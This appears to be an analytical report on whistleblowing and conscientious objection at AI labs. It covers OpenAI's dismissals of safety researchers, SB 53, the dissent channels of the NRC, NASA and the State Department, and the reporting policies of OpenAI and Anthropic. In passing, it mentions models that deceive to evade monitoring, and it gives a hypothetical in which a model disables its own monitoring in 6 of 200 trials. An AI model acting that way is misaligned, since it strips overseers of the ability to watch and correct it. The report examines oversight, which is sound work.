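This paragraph assumes that all three worked in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni almost certainly qualify, because they worked on detecting models that deceive people to get around monitoring. Wang probably does too, because she worked on safety cases, which are assessments of risk. OpenAI might point out that she was a programme manager, as Forlini describes her, but the law does not require a research job.

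Whether any of them made a protected disclosure is a harder question. SB 53 protects reports to certain officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to METR, Redwood or Greenblatt. If the three had told Greenblatt that Astra posed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not have protected the message even if they were right. Federal trade-secret law wouldn't have helped either. It gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to people who disclose them to an outside research group.

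Their best claim would rest on something they said inside the company before October. Suppose Korbak had told his manager in August that the fall in monitorability made it materially more likely that a model could cause a catastrophe without anyone noticing. That could be a protected report of danger. If he had said that OpenAI was violating its published safety framework, California's general whistleblower law could also protect him, even though making such reports was part of his job.

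But the researchers have not published any report of this kind, and a general campaign for more readable models might only be an argument about strategy. Their letter to OpenAI's safety groups can't have caused the dismissals, because they sent it afterwards.

The House Democrats' letter describes an internal warning that comes much closer to what the law protects. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to Constantin, who notes that the letter cites The New York Times. No public account identifies either employee as one of the three dismissed researchers. If either was, that person's claim would be much stronger.

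To win under SB 53's contributing-factor test, the researchers would need a dated report, proof that the people who investigated or dismissed them knew about it, and some evidence that the report affected the decision to dismiss them. Balesni would also want messages in which managers approved his outside contacts. Colleagues who had spoken to METR in similar ways and kept their jobs could be valuable witnesses.

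To show that it would have dismissed them anyway, OpenAI would need the policies in force at the time, proof that the three knew about them, and a record of what they shared. Because the messages disappeared, both OpenAI and the researchers may be unable to prove whether a deleted chat contained a secret. Greenblatt could testify about what he received, but a judge might consider him a friendly witness.

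The phone searches raise a separate legal issue because California generally bars employers from asking for access to employees' personal social media, which the statute defines broadly enough to include text messages. OpenAI would probably rely on the statute's exception for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Whether the exception applied would depend on what evidence the company had against each person before it asked, and how much of the phone it looked at. An unlawful search could give the researchers another claim, but it would not prove that the dismissals were retaliation.

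### Ryan Beiermeister and the "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in early January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", the radio station KFGO reported.

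Her opposition to erotic content was probably not a protected disclosure, because adults may lawfully read such content and it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Her concerns about child exploitation could have a better chance of protection under California's general whistleblower law if she told her managers that weak safeguards would lead the company to break the law. The public reports do not include enough of what she said to establish whether she did.

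The timing of her dismissal, soon after her objections, is not strong evidence of retaliation. Objecting to risky products is a large part of a safety executive's job, so a dismissal on almost any date would come soon after an objection. OpenAI also had a legal duty to the colleague, so it could not ignore a discrimination complaint just because the accused employee had criticised a product.

An investigator can examine the allegation that Beiermeister discriminated against a colleague separately from her views on erotica, and OpenAI's records should show how it treated other managers who faced similar complaints. The allegations against Korbak and Balesni are much harder to separate from their safety work. They considered talking to outside safety researchers part of their jobs, and by their account this was what OpenAI objected to. An investigator would have to examine individual messages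 and decide whether each one was authorised collaboration, a leak or something in between.

### How unclear rules deter other staff

OpenAI had a very similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024 it dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI also reportedly objected to his conversations about AI policy with outsiders, including a think tank. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal at OpenAI.

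This history supports both sides. It supports the claim of Korbak, Wang and Balesni that OpenAI staff commonly talked to outside researchers. But it also gave them a warning, since anyone who worked on safety at OpenAI in 2026 could have known that the company had dismissed people over such contacts. It does not seem to have given them a clear rule about which contacts were allowed.

Suppose a researcher finds an odd test result and wants an expert at METR to look at it. She could remove the model's name and most of the numbers, but she does not know whether that is enough. If she sends it and has removed too little, she may lose her job and all her unvested equity, whereas probably nobody will ever know if she keeps it to herself. Most people in her position would share much less than the company permits, so the expert might never see an important result.

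The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff doesn't depend on the company's motive. They know only that it dismissed three people who worked closely with outside safety groups, and that it has not said what they did. Wang said the message to them was "you could be next, without being told why". Even if the three did leak secrets, honest staff still can't tell how to avoid the same mistake.

Wang's case could also discourage people from admitting mistakes that a security team needs to hear about quickly. By her account, she lost her job over an accident she had promptly reported. OpenAI may have evidence that there was more to it, but an employee who believes her version might say nothing about the next misdirected email, and the company would not learn that somebody had access to the wrong inbox.

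There is still little evidence that staff are afraid, and most of it comes from the three researchers, who have a stake in the dispute. In November more than two dozen sources spoke to a reporter about fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. That should not reassure OpenAI much, because if staff think an authorised conversation with METR could get them fired, some may decide that talking anonymously to a journalist is safer.

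## Formal dissent procedures at the nuclear regulator, NASA and the labs

OpenAI already had a published policy on raising concerns when it dismissed the three safety researchers. Such policies are new at AI labs, but NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, have worked for much longer on ways for engineers to record a disagreement without resigning or leaking. OpenAI's policy lacks the expert panel and right of appeal that the NRC offers.

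### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

The NRC expects staff who disagree with a decision to talk to their supervisor first. Under its Open Door Policy, they can also take any work-related concern to any manager. These conversations require no forms and have no deadlines, and the agency hopes they will settle most disputes.

While the NRC is still drafting a document, an employee can file a non-concurrence, but only if they helped to write or review it. The employee explains the objection on a form that begins with the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2019), and can ask for a response. The objection then goes with the draft through the approval chain, so whoever signs the document has seen it. A similar process at an AI lab would let a tester attach a dissent to a safety report before executives approve a release.

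Staff rarely use the non-concurrence process. The NRC has several thousand employees, but an agency chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. That could mean informal talks work well or staff are reluctant to file.

### A Differing Professional Opinion, from filing to appeal

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can challenge a position the agency has adopted by filing a Differing Professional Opinion under Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023). Nearly all employees can file, alone or in a group, and so can contractors. Filers must describe the agency's position, explain why they disagree, say what could happen if the agency ignores their view, and propose alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity.

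The agency aims to decide within 135 business days, in five stages:

1. A programme manager screens the filing within 10 business days. Pay grievances and allegations of misconduct go elsewhere.
2. The manager may spend another 10 days trying to get the filer and the responsible official to agree.
3. The agency appoints a panel within 10 days. It normally has three members, including one from the filer's list of suggestions if there is one. The filer's supervisor cannot chair it, and people who helped to form the disputed position should not sit on it if the agency can avoid this.
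4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the filer, investigates, and reports within 75 days. It should not consider the filer's motives or qualifications.
5. A senior official decides within 30 days and explains the decision in writing.

Employees then have 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency aims to decide appeals within 77 business days, and the appeal decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

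The panel's report is only advice, and the official who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. This makes the panel's independence less valuable, though an appeal partly corrects for the problem, at least for employees.

The procedure can also be too slow to affect the decision. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC approved both requests, and staff filed formal opposition. At today's target pace, a review of the opposition would take more than twice as long as the extension. The rules allow a faster review when safety requires it. AI labs would need that option often, since they can release a new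 model within weeks of testing it.

When a case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without their name. Management decides whether to publish it, but must keep the file for 30 years and post the outcome on an internal website for staff. A future investigator could therefore find out who warned the agency and how it replied.

Filers can work on their case during paid hours. Managers may not mark them down for it in performance reviews, and anyone who retaliates can face discipline. The programme does not accept anonymous filings, but someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file for them. The rules also define a "chilling effect" as a reasonable perception that management is suppressing differing views or will punish them. The NRC can therefore treat fear among staff as a problem without proving that anyone retaliated. OpenAI's dismissal of the three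 researchers could have a chilling effect in this sense even if it was justified in every case.

None of this helps someone who wants to refuse work. An NRC engineer with a conscientious objection gets a hearing and a written answer, but the directive requires filers to carry out tasks that follow from the final decision "even if they disagree".

### The NRC's repeated repairs

The NRC has reviewed these procedures many times. In 2001 it appointed a panel of managers and a union representative to judge how well the professional-opinion process worked, which led to the *2002 Special Review Panel Report*. The agency's inspector general later told managers, in *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, to define their expectations for that process and explain them clearly to staff. In 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal and chilling effects, and in 2019 a project based on staff's concerns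 and suggestions recommended further changes to both programmes. In response to this work, the agency's 2023 directive added the early attempt at agreement, new deadlines and a meeting at the start of each appeal.

So much repair work suggests that staff can still fear reprisal after an agency bans it. It also shows that the agency keeps asking staff whether the rule works. The office that runs the programme can ask the inspector general how many reprisal complaints staff have made and how many of those complaints investigators have upheld, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish the totals.

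Some outsiders think the NRC spends too much effort on dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the response to a differing view depend on its safety significance. The Alliance promotes advanced reactors and would benefit from faster licensing, but the recommendation is sensible. A three-person panel is a lot of effort for a minor dispute, and staff may lose patience with a procedure that treats every objection as equally serious.

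### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's technical authorities

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and withdrew it. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' opposition.

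In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling that decision wrong but didn't send it. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's training presentation *Dissenting Opinions* cites mishaps and tragedies in which decision-makers never heard technically sound objections.

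NASA's present system comes mainly from the Columbia investigation. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, so that its members would lose nothing by delaying a launch. NASA now has three kinds of technical authority, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. Under the 2008 rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, project managers must follow a technical authority's direction about its own requirements, but they can ask for a review at a higher level if they disagree.

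Any individual can also raise a "Formal Dissent", which NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person thinks is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review. The dissent can go up to the agency's head, and technical authorities are responsible for guiding it there. Under NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, it is not enough for an employee to think another option is better or to dislike a decision they can live with. The employee needs a sound rationale and must specifically ask for a recorded review.

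This system addresses what went wrong with Challenger better than a hotline would. The Thiokol engineers had already told everyone in the meeting what they thought, so they didn't need anonymity. They needed their objection to reach someone who could stop the launch. But the definition would not suit every objector at an AI lab. An engineer who thought a mission was morally wrong would have to argue instead that it was bad for NASA.

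### The State Department's guaranteed reply

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send objections to foreign policy directly to senior officials. The department promises a substantive reply, but it does not appoint a panel to decide who is right, and the Secretary of State can keep the policy after answering the objection.

In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's restrictions on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, said publicly that they should "get with the program or they can go". The dissent did not end the restrictions.

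*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of federal dissent channels by the government watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that report dissent to leaders from those that try to resolve it. Agencies mostly offer the second kind for technical disputes. That makes sense, because experts can investigate whether a generator is adequate, but they cannot settle whether a travel ban is just. POGO found few public examples of dissent changing a policy through any of these channels, although agencies may not publicize such changes.

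A lab would probably need both kinds. A panel could examine a claim that a new model hides its reasoning from monitors. A dissent procedure may only be able to offer a reasoned reply to an employee who thinks building the model is wrong whatever the panel finds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees and contractors. It separates misconduct (breaking a law or company policy, or creating a workplace hazard) from "AI Safety Concerns" (good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society).

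Anthropic's published process is narrower. The July 2026 version of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, lets staff report suspected breaches of that policy. Anthropic first published the detailed reporting rules in December 2025. According to the policy's change log, the company later widened the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

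| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a safety report? | The Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Does it reach the board? | Compliance may send it to the board's Safety and Security Committee | The board gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach with a material safety risk |
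| Does it reach an outsider? | Not routinely, but staff may go to public authorities without telling OpenAI | Not routinely, but an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |
| Does it cover dangers that break no rule? | Yes | Not through this process |
| Does it let staff refuse lawful work on moral grounds? | No | No |
| What protection does it promise? | No retaliation for good-faith reports or for refusing to take part in misconduct | No retaliation, and no contract term that stops staff from publicly raising safety concerns |

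OpenAI's policy would let a researcher report that a lawful release is too dangerous. At Anthropic, the same researcher would have to find a breach of the safety policy, and there may be none if executives followed every step but accepted more risk than the researcher would. The researcher could still complain to a manager or in public, but Anthropic's reporting process would not require anyone to investigate.

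OpenAI's handling of safety concerns is less impressive. Compliance staff and experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can close the matter as a business or policy decision. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI promises an answer, but not an independent judgement on whether the danger is real. Its process is therefore closer to the State Department's channel than to the NRC's, even though many of the disputes are technical.

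Anthropic's board is more certain to learn of a report, because the quarterly updates include complaints that investigators did not uphold. When a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In December 2025, such complaints went to the company's president. The officer is still a much weaker check than a NASA technical authority. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. When the reporting rules came out, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large financial stake in the company.

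Anthropic also takes the unusual step of sharing unredacted versions of its risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. This makes it harder for the company to mislead the public unnoticed, but employees still need to feel safe enough to object.

Both policies offer very little to someone worried about harm to the models themselves. A test that distresses a model does not obviously harm a customer, a third party or society, and Anthropic's safety policy is about catastrophic risks to people. OpenAI's promise to protect people who refuse to take part in misconduct helps an engineer whose manager tells them to break the company's safety rules, but not one who objects to following those rules.

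OpenAI's policy also lists using unauthorised communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Staff who read it before messaging an outside researcher on Signal would have had some warning. But they would not have learned from it which conversations with evaluators OpenAI allowed, which was the central question in the autumn dismissals.

### How outsiders rate the policies

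The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Germany, rates how open companies are about their reporting systems. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes three levels. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who receives reports, how investigations work and how people can appeal. At Level 2, it provides evidence of results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and how satisfied whistleblowers were.

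AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic as the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system. It says Anthropic had informally given METR, an outside evaluation group, some information about staff use of the system. But AIWI had found no major lab that regularly published usage figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell a lab with few problems from one where staff are afraid to report them.

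As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies for raising concerns, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The Information reported that an unnamed company had responded to AIWI's request to publish with a cease-and-desist letter in 2025. AIWI also cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems that placed Google in the bottom three. That is a poor sign for DeepMind staff, though the evaluation covered Google as a whole.

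AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. It judged that the 2026 revision significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. Its remaining criticisms are serious: the policy offers no appeal, the Compliance team's independence from executives is unclear, and the promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires. The policy also does not mention the monthly updates that California law gives safety staff. OpenAI may provide these anyway, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them.

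The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses the quality of AI companies' whistleblowing policies as well as their openness. The criteria in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) include secure records, training for managers and investigators, outside certification, and protection for reports about broken safety commitments. All seven companies scored zero for training and for rules on how long they keep reports. Only OpenAI had published its policy by then, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy more than bad practice.

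The Institute also asks companies about their systems. In Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its whistleblowing staff need management's approval before they can investigate, which would be a serious weakness if the complaint was about management. In the Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), from November, other companies said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. These are the companies' own descriptions, and nobody has tested them.

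The Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 on gag clauses and OpenAI and Google 7 each, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero. Google's score looks too high given the lifetime non-disparagement clause at DeepMind that Sofia Liguori later publicised.

Staff may distrust even a good policy. AIWI interviewed current and former lab workers and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey does not show how common this fear is.

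AIWI also warns that people who reported internally make up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report to their employer first, including about three quarters of those who later won awards from the US financial regulator, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting externally. The figure also doesn't show that most internal reports lead to retaliation. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report is still sound.

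### Internal teams and outside auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could give staff another place to take concerns. Koch and two co-authors explain that one of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

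Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The reported terms do not appear to give employees a right to speak to the auditor in private. An auditor who meets only the people management chooses could easily miss an engineer who thinks the tests are inadequate. The auditor's independence will also depend on who selects and pays it. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable model. They bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company and require approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock.

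An internal safety team is no guarantee either. NASA had safety staff when Columbia flew, but they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The January standards will matter most if they require a lab's safety team to have its own budget and a way to reach the board without going through the executives responsible for the next release.

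## How a lab could handle a refusal or a disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for staff who want to report a problem, but neither lets staff refuse lawful work on moral grounds. A lab that wanted to allow such refusals could base most of its procedure on those of employment law, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator.

In 2017 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, agreed that researchers should be free to withdraw from a project "if their conscience so dictates" when it undermines human welfare, dignity or rights, or could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. UNESCO's non-binding *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) also covers researchers at private companies. It asks employers to protect objectors from retribution and to define any exceptions "as explicitly and narrowly as possible".

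The law professor Whittney Barth (2025), in *AI's Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace*, considers a model for technology companies based on the conscience clauses for abortion. In an interview, *What happens when AI clashes with religious belief?* (Van Witsen, 2026), she says she would limit it to people who develop AI and let them object for secular reasons. She thinks harm to third parties, a common complaint about medical conscience clauses, is less of a worry in technology. That seems right for most training work, but people outside the company can be hurt if nobody runs a safety test.

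A few employers have already excused staff from using AI. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes a Unitarian Universalist software engineer and a humanist university administrator who each obtained an exemption. Both employers agreed, so neither case is a legal precedent. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026) expects such claims to "fail miserably" when employers contest them. Excusing someone from using a tool is also much easier than excusing someone whose job is to build it.

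### Eight steps, from the job offer to the pay review

In the table, "legal duty" means a duty under US federal law, and it applies only to beliefs that count as religious. A lab that took the same steps for secular objectors would be doing so voluntarily.

| Step | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants which contested tasks the job may involve | Borrowed, with an addition | Italian laboratories must tell staff about their right to object; the list of tasks is new |
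| Accept a short written request | Borrowed | Italy's one-page form; US law requires only that the employer understand the conflict |
| Reassign the person while the request is pending | Borrowed | The US military |
| Give the decision to someone outside the reporting line | Borrowed | The US military and the NRC |
| Check sincerity without judging whether the belief is true | Legal duty | *Seeger* and later cases |
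| Look for other work, then decide with reasons and by a deadline | Legal duty to look; the rest borrowed | Title VII; the NRC |
| Allow an appeal | Borrowed | The NRC |
| Check the objector's pay and promotion later | New | The law bans retaliation but does not require this check |

What happened at the AI company Clarifai shows why the list of tasks matters. Liz O'Sullivan joined in 2017 and months later was working in an office with paper over its windows. According to *Unethical Engineering* (2022), the chief executive told her team only that they were saving lives, and they learned from project documents that their customer was the Department of Defense. He later said that the technology would probably go into autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan resigned the next day because she had to follow her conscience, she says in Fortune's *At Amazon, Google and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking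 Out* (2019). With such a list, Clarifai could have found out before the project started that she would not do this work.

A lab should describe the tasks and let applicants raise any objections themselves, because asking people about their beliefs could lead to a discrimination claim. It also shouldn't hold an applicant's silence against them later. The EEOC recognises in its compliance manual that people may hide a belief when applying for a job because they fear discrimination. *Groff* replaced the manual's test for undue hardship, but the manual's advice on procedure is still useful.

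The request can be half a page. It should name the tasks, say that taking part would violate a serious moral or religious conviction, and suggest other work. An optional line where the employee can say the objection is religious would protect both sides. In *Zarn v. Minnesota Department of Human Services* (2026), an employee who objected to a Covid policy lost his claim because he had not told his employer that his reasons were religious, according to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (2026). If the request also contains a factual warning, such as a fault in the monitoring, the lab should send the warning to its safety team the same day. Otherwise the lab may lose track of it once the employee has moved to other work.

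The manager would then take the person off the task within a day, at the same pay. This is unlikely to be an undue hardship, since the National Law Review notes that temporary costs do not count as one under *Groff*.

The decision-maker needs permission to see the project and should have no stake in its deadline. One trained person could handle a request to skip a single test, and a panel of three could handle cases in which someone might lose their job. The manager would give evidence about staffing but would not vote.

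An EEOC ruling from May 2026 shows how a sincerity check can go wrong. Three employees of the Bureau of Indian Education had refused the Covid vaccine because of its connection with fetal cells. The bureau had a panel question them about other medicines they took. The EEOC found this questioning discriminatory in itself and called it "gotcha-style", according to Religion Clause's *Adversarial Questioning of Employees Claiming Religious Accommodations Violated Title VII* (2026). The EEOC still allowed a measured inquiry into whether the conviction was sincere. A lab could ask an employee who objects to distress tests when she came to her view and which tasks it rules out. It should not try to catch her out by asking how she treats other machines.

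Ten working days should be enough for most decisions. The NRC allows itself 135, but it settles technical disputes, while a lab only has to find out whether someone else can do the work. If the lab turns down a request, it should list the alternatives it considered and explain why each would fail. This is also in the lab's own interest. The EEOC manual says that failing to talk to the employee is not in itself a violation, but that some employers who made no effort had no evidence of hardship in court. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Strengthen Religious Accommodation Rights Post-Groff* (2025) similarly reads two recent EEOC decisions as calling for a "robust and well-documented" process.

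An appeal could go to someone who does not answer to the executive in charge of the project, with another ten-day limit. The temporary arrangement should continue until the appeal ends.

The check on pay is the only step with no obvious precedent. Six, twelve and twenty-four months after the request, someone outside the objector's management chain would compare the objector's ratings, equity grants and promotions with those of colleagues who had similar records before the request. A lab with five objectors can't learn much from averages, so the reviewer should also read the written reasons for each decision and look at which projects managers offered the person. Salary alone would not have shown why Grace Pierce left Ortho.

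### An engineer who will not train a self-improving model

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on an eight-person team that trains models. The lab starts training a model to do AI research, so that it can help build better versions of itself. She writes that she will not write, launch or repair the training code for this model, or direct AI agents to do so, because she believes that would be taking part in a gamble with other people's lives. She offers to keep working on the lab's other models.

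Federal law would probably not help her. In *Bowlin v. Judah Christian School* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held that plaintiffs whose "moral conscience" forbade medically unnecessary Covid tests had not stated a religious belief, the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights reports. How she is treated will therefore depend mostly on the lab's own policy.

The lab could grant her request by moving her to another model and keeping her level, equity and prospects the same. Her objection is to hands-on work, so both she and the lab can tell which tasks it covers.

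If an employee refuses on grounds of conscience to work on a project, the lab could decline to cancel it or to let her choose her replacement. It could also decline to excuse her from maintaining a software library that every project uses, although it should offer her a transfer if she cannot accept that. She may not get the job she would most like, since an employer can choose among alternatives that remove the conflict. The lab can end her access to the project's files, as it would for anyone else who left.

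If an employee refuses to work on a self-improving model, the lab should never make her prove that such models are dangerous, ask her to sign a statement that this one is safe, or raise complaints about her performance at the meeting where it reassigns her. It also should not treat her as a security risk just because she objected, since someone who planned to sabotage the training run would have had little reason to announce her opposition.

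### How many objectors a team can absorb

If *n* people share a duty equally and *k* of them stop doing it, each of the others does *n*/(*n* − *k*) times as much as before. For the engineer's team of eight, that is 8/(8 − *k*). The last column of the table assumes someone has to watch the training run for 32 hours a week.

| Objectors | Load on each remaining person | Hours each per week |
|---|---|---|
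| 0 | 1.00 | 4 h |
| 1 | 1.14 | 4 h 34 min |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5 h 20 min |
| 3 | 1.60 | 6 h 24 min |
| 4 | 2.00 | 8 h |

Each objection adds more to the load on willing colleagues than the one before. The first raises it by 0.14 and the fourth by 0.40. By the same measure, gynaecologists in Italy who are willing to perform abortions carry a load of about 2.3.

These figures overstate the burden if the objectors take on other work in exchange. With one objector, each of the seven colleagues spends 34 more minutes a week watching the run but can hand the objector 34 minutes of other work, so nobody has to work longer. The duty still falls on fewer people, which matters a lot if it means night shifts or reading disturbing transcripts, and very little if it means routine paperwork.

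A lab could decide in advance the load at which it will recruit or transfer someone in. If it chose 1.33, it would start looking for another person after a second objection in the team of eight. The lab should not refuse the first objector just because others might follow. Giving exemptions only to whoever asks first would encourage people to object early and broadly. When several people ask at once, it makes more sense to transfer whoever can move most easily.

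### When the lab can fairly say no

A lab can fairly refuse an exemption when it can show that granting it would do real damage and that no alternative would avoid this. Two cases summarised by the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights suggest how much evidence the lab would need. In *Smith v. City of Atlantic City* (2025), a firefighter wanted to wear a beard, which could stop his breathing mask from sealing. The court rejected the city's defence because his post rarely involved fighting fires, so the risk was "vanishingly small". In *Bordeaux v. Lions Gate* (2025), an actress refused the Covid vaccine. Her exposure to an infected person would have shut down production for ten days, at an estimated cost of $1.5 million to $3 million, and the court accepted that this was an undue hardship.

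A lab that says only "the project might slip" has a claim closer to the one in the firefighter's beard case. Its claim is closer to the television production case if a schedule shows that the run would stop for six weeks because only the objector and one colleague can repair it, and the colleague is on leave. The remedy should also match the problem, so a six-week gap might justify postponing the exemption until the colleague returns, but not refusing it permanently.

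The lab should then consider a transfer. The EEOC manual gives the example of a nurse on a labour ward who could not assist with abortions. The hospital had too few people willing to swap with her, so it offered her a vacant post in newborn intensive care with the same pay and benefits. The manual treats the offer as lawful. Under the manual, an employer may transfer someone to a lower-paid job only if no equivalent one is available.

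The formula should count only people who can do the work. If two of the eight engineers understand the training code and one objects, the other's load doubles. If the objector is the only one who understands it, nobody else can take over the work.

The lab could delay the run, hire someone or train a colleague. It can fairly require the objector to hand over her notes, but it should be careful about asking her to find or persuade her replacement. The EEOC manual discusses a similar case, in which workers believe it is wrong to induce anyone else to work on the Sabbath. Allowing these workers to arrange a swap isn't enough, so the employer has to help find the substitute.

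If the lab finds no alternative after a few months, and the job consists mainly of the refused work, it may fairly dismiss the person with notice and let them keep their vested equity. But this will seldom get the run finished sooner. The only expert can resign whenever she likes, so the lab already depended on her consent, and if it dismisses her it also loses all the other work she was willing to do.

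### A tester who wants to publish a concern

Suppose a safety tester at the same lab finds that a new model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 trials. She reports this, and executives reply that they understand the risk and will release the model anyway. Her appeal fails, and she wants to publish her findings, with transcripts.

If she got no answer from the internal review by the deadline, the lab has a weak case for asking her to wait longer. If independent reviewers examined the trials and gave reasons for disagreeing, she may be wrong, and a fair article would include their reasons. In both cases she should be free to say she disagrees with the release.

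SB 53 would probably protect her if she reported the danger to California's Attorney General, but it does not cover publication, so she would need the lab's permission to publish. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for a promise of this kind of permission. UNESCO recommends that employers keep limits on publication to a minimum, write them into the terms of employment and let researchers appeal.

The lab could let her publish her conclusion, the number of failures and a general description of the test. It could also show the full transcripts to an outside expert whom both sides accept. A team other than the one she is criticising should review her draft within ten working days, marking each passage it wants removed and explaining what harm that passage could do. If the lab misses the deadline, she should be able to publish anything not on a written list of secrets.

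The lab could withhold the prompts that made the model disable its monitoring, details of the model's design, or an unfixed security flaw. It could reasonably delay the disclosure for a few weeks to fix such a flaw, but usually not until after the launch, because the warning would then come too late to affect the decision.

The lab should never remove a conclusion because it is embarrassing, threaten her vested equity, or require her to notify it before she contacts a regulator. If she publishes the secret details anyway, the lab can discipline her, and American law would probably not protect her. But she should receive the same punishment as an executive who gave those details to a journalist writing a flattering profile. If the executive would only be reminded of the policy, firing her would look like punishment for her criticism.

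### What the procedure should not protect

An objector who secretly slows down or spoils the work loses the protection of the procedure, however sincere the belief. Colleagues may unknowingly rely on the damaged result, which at a frontier lab may be a safety measure. A lab should still investigate an objector suspected of sabotage as it would anyone else, because someone who has objected openly will sometimes write bad code for ordinary reasons.

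The procedure should also exclude leaks of model weights or unfixed security flaws, because nobody can undo a leak and the people who obtain the material may be more dangerous than the lab. The same applies to an employee who copies a model's weights to save it from deletion.

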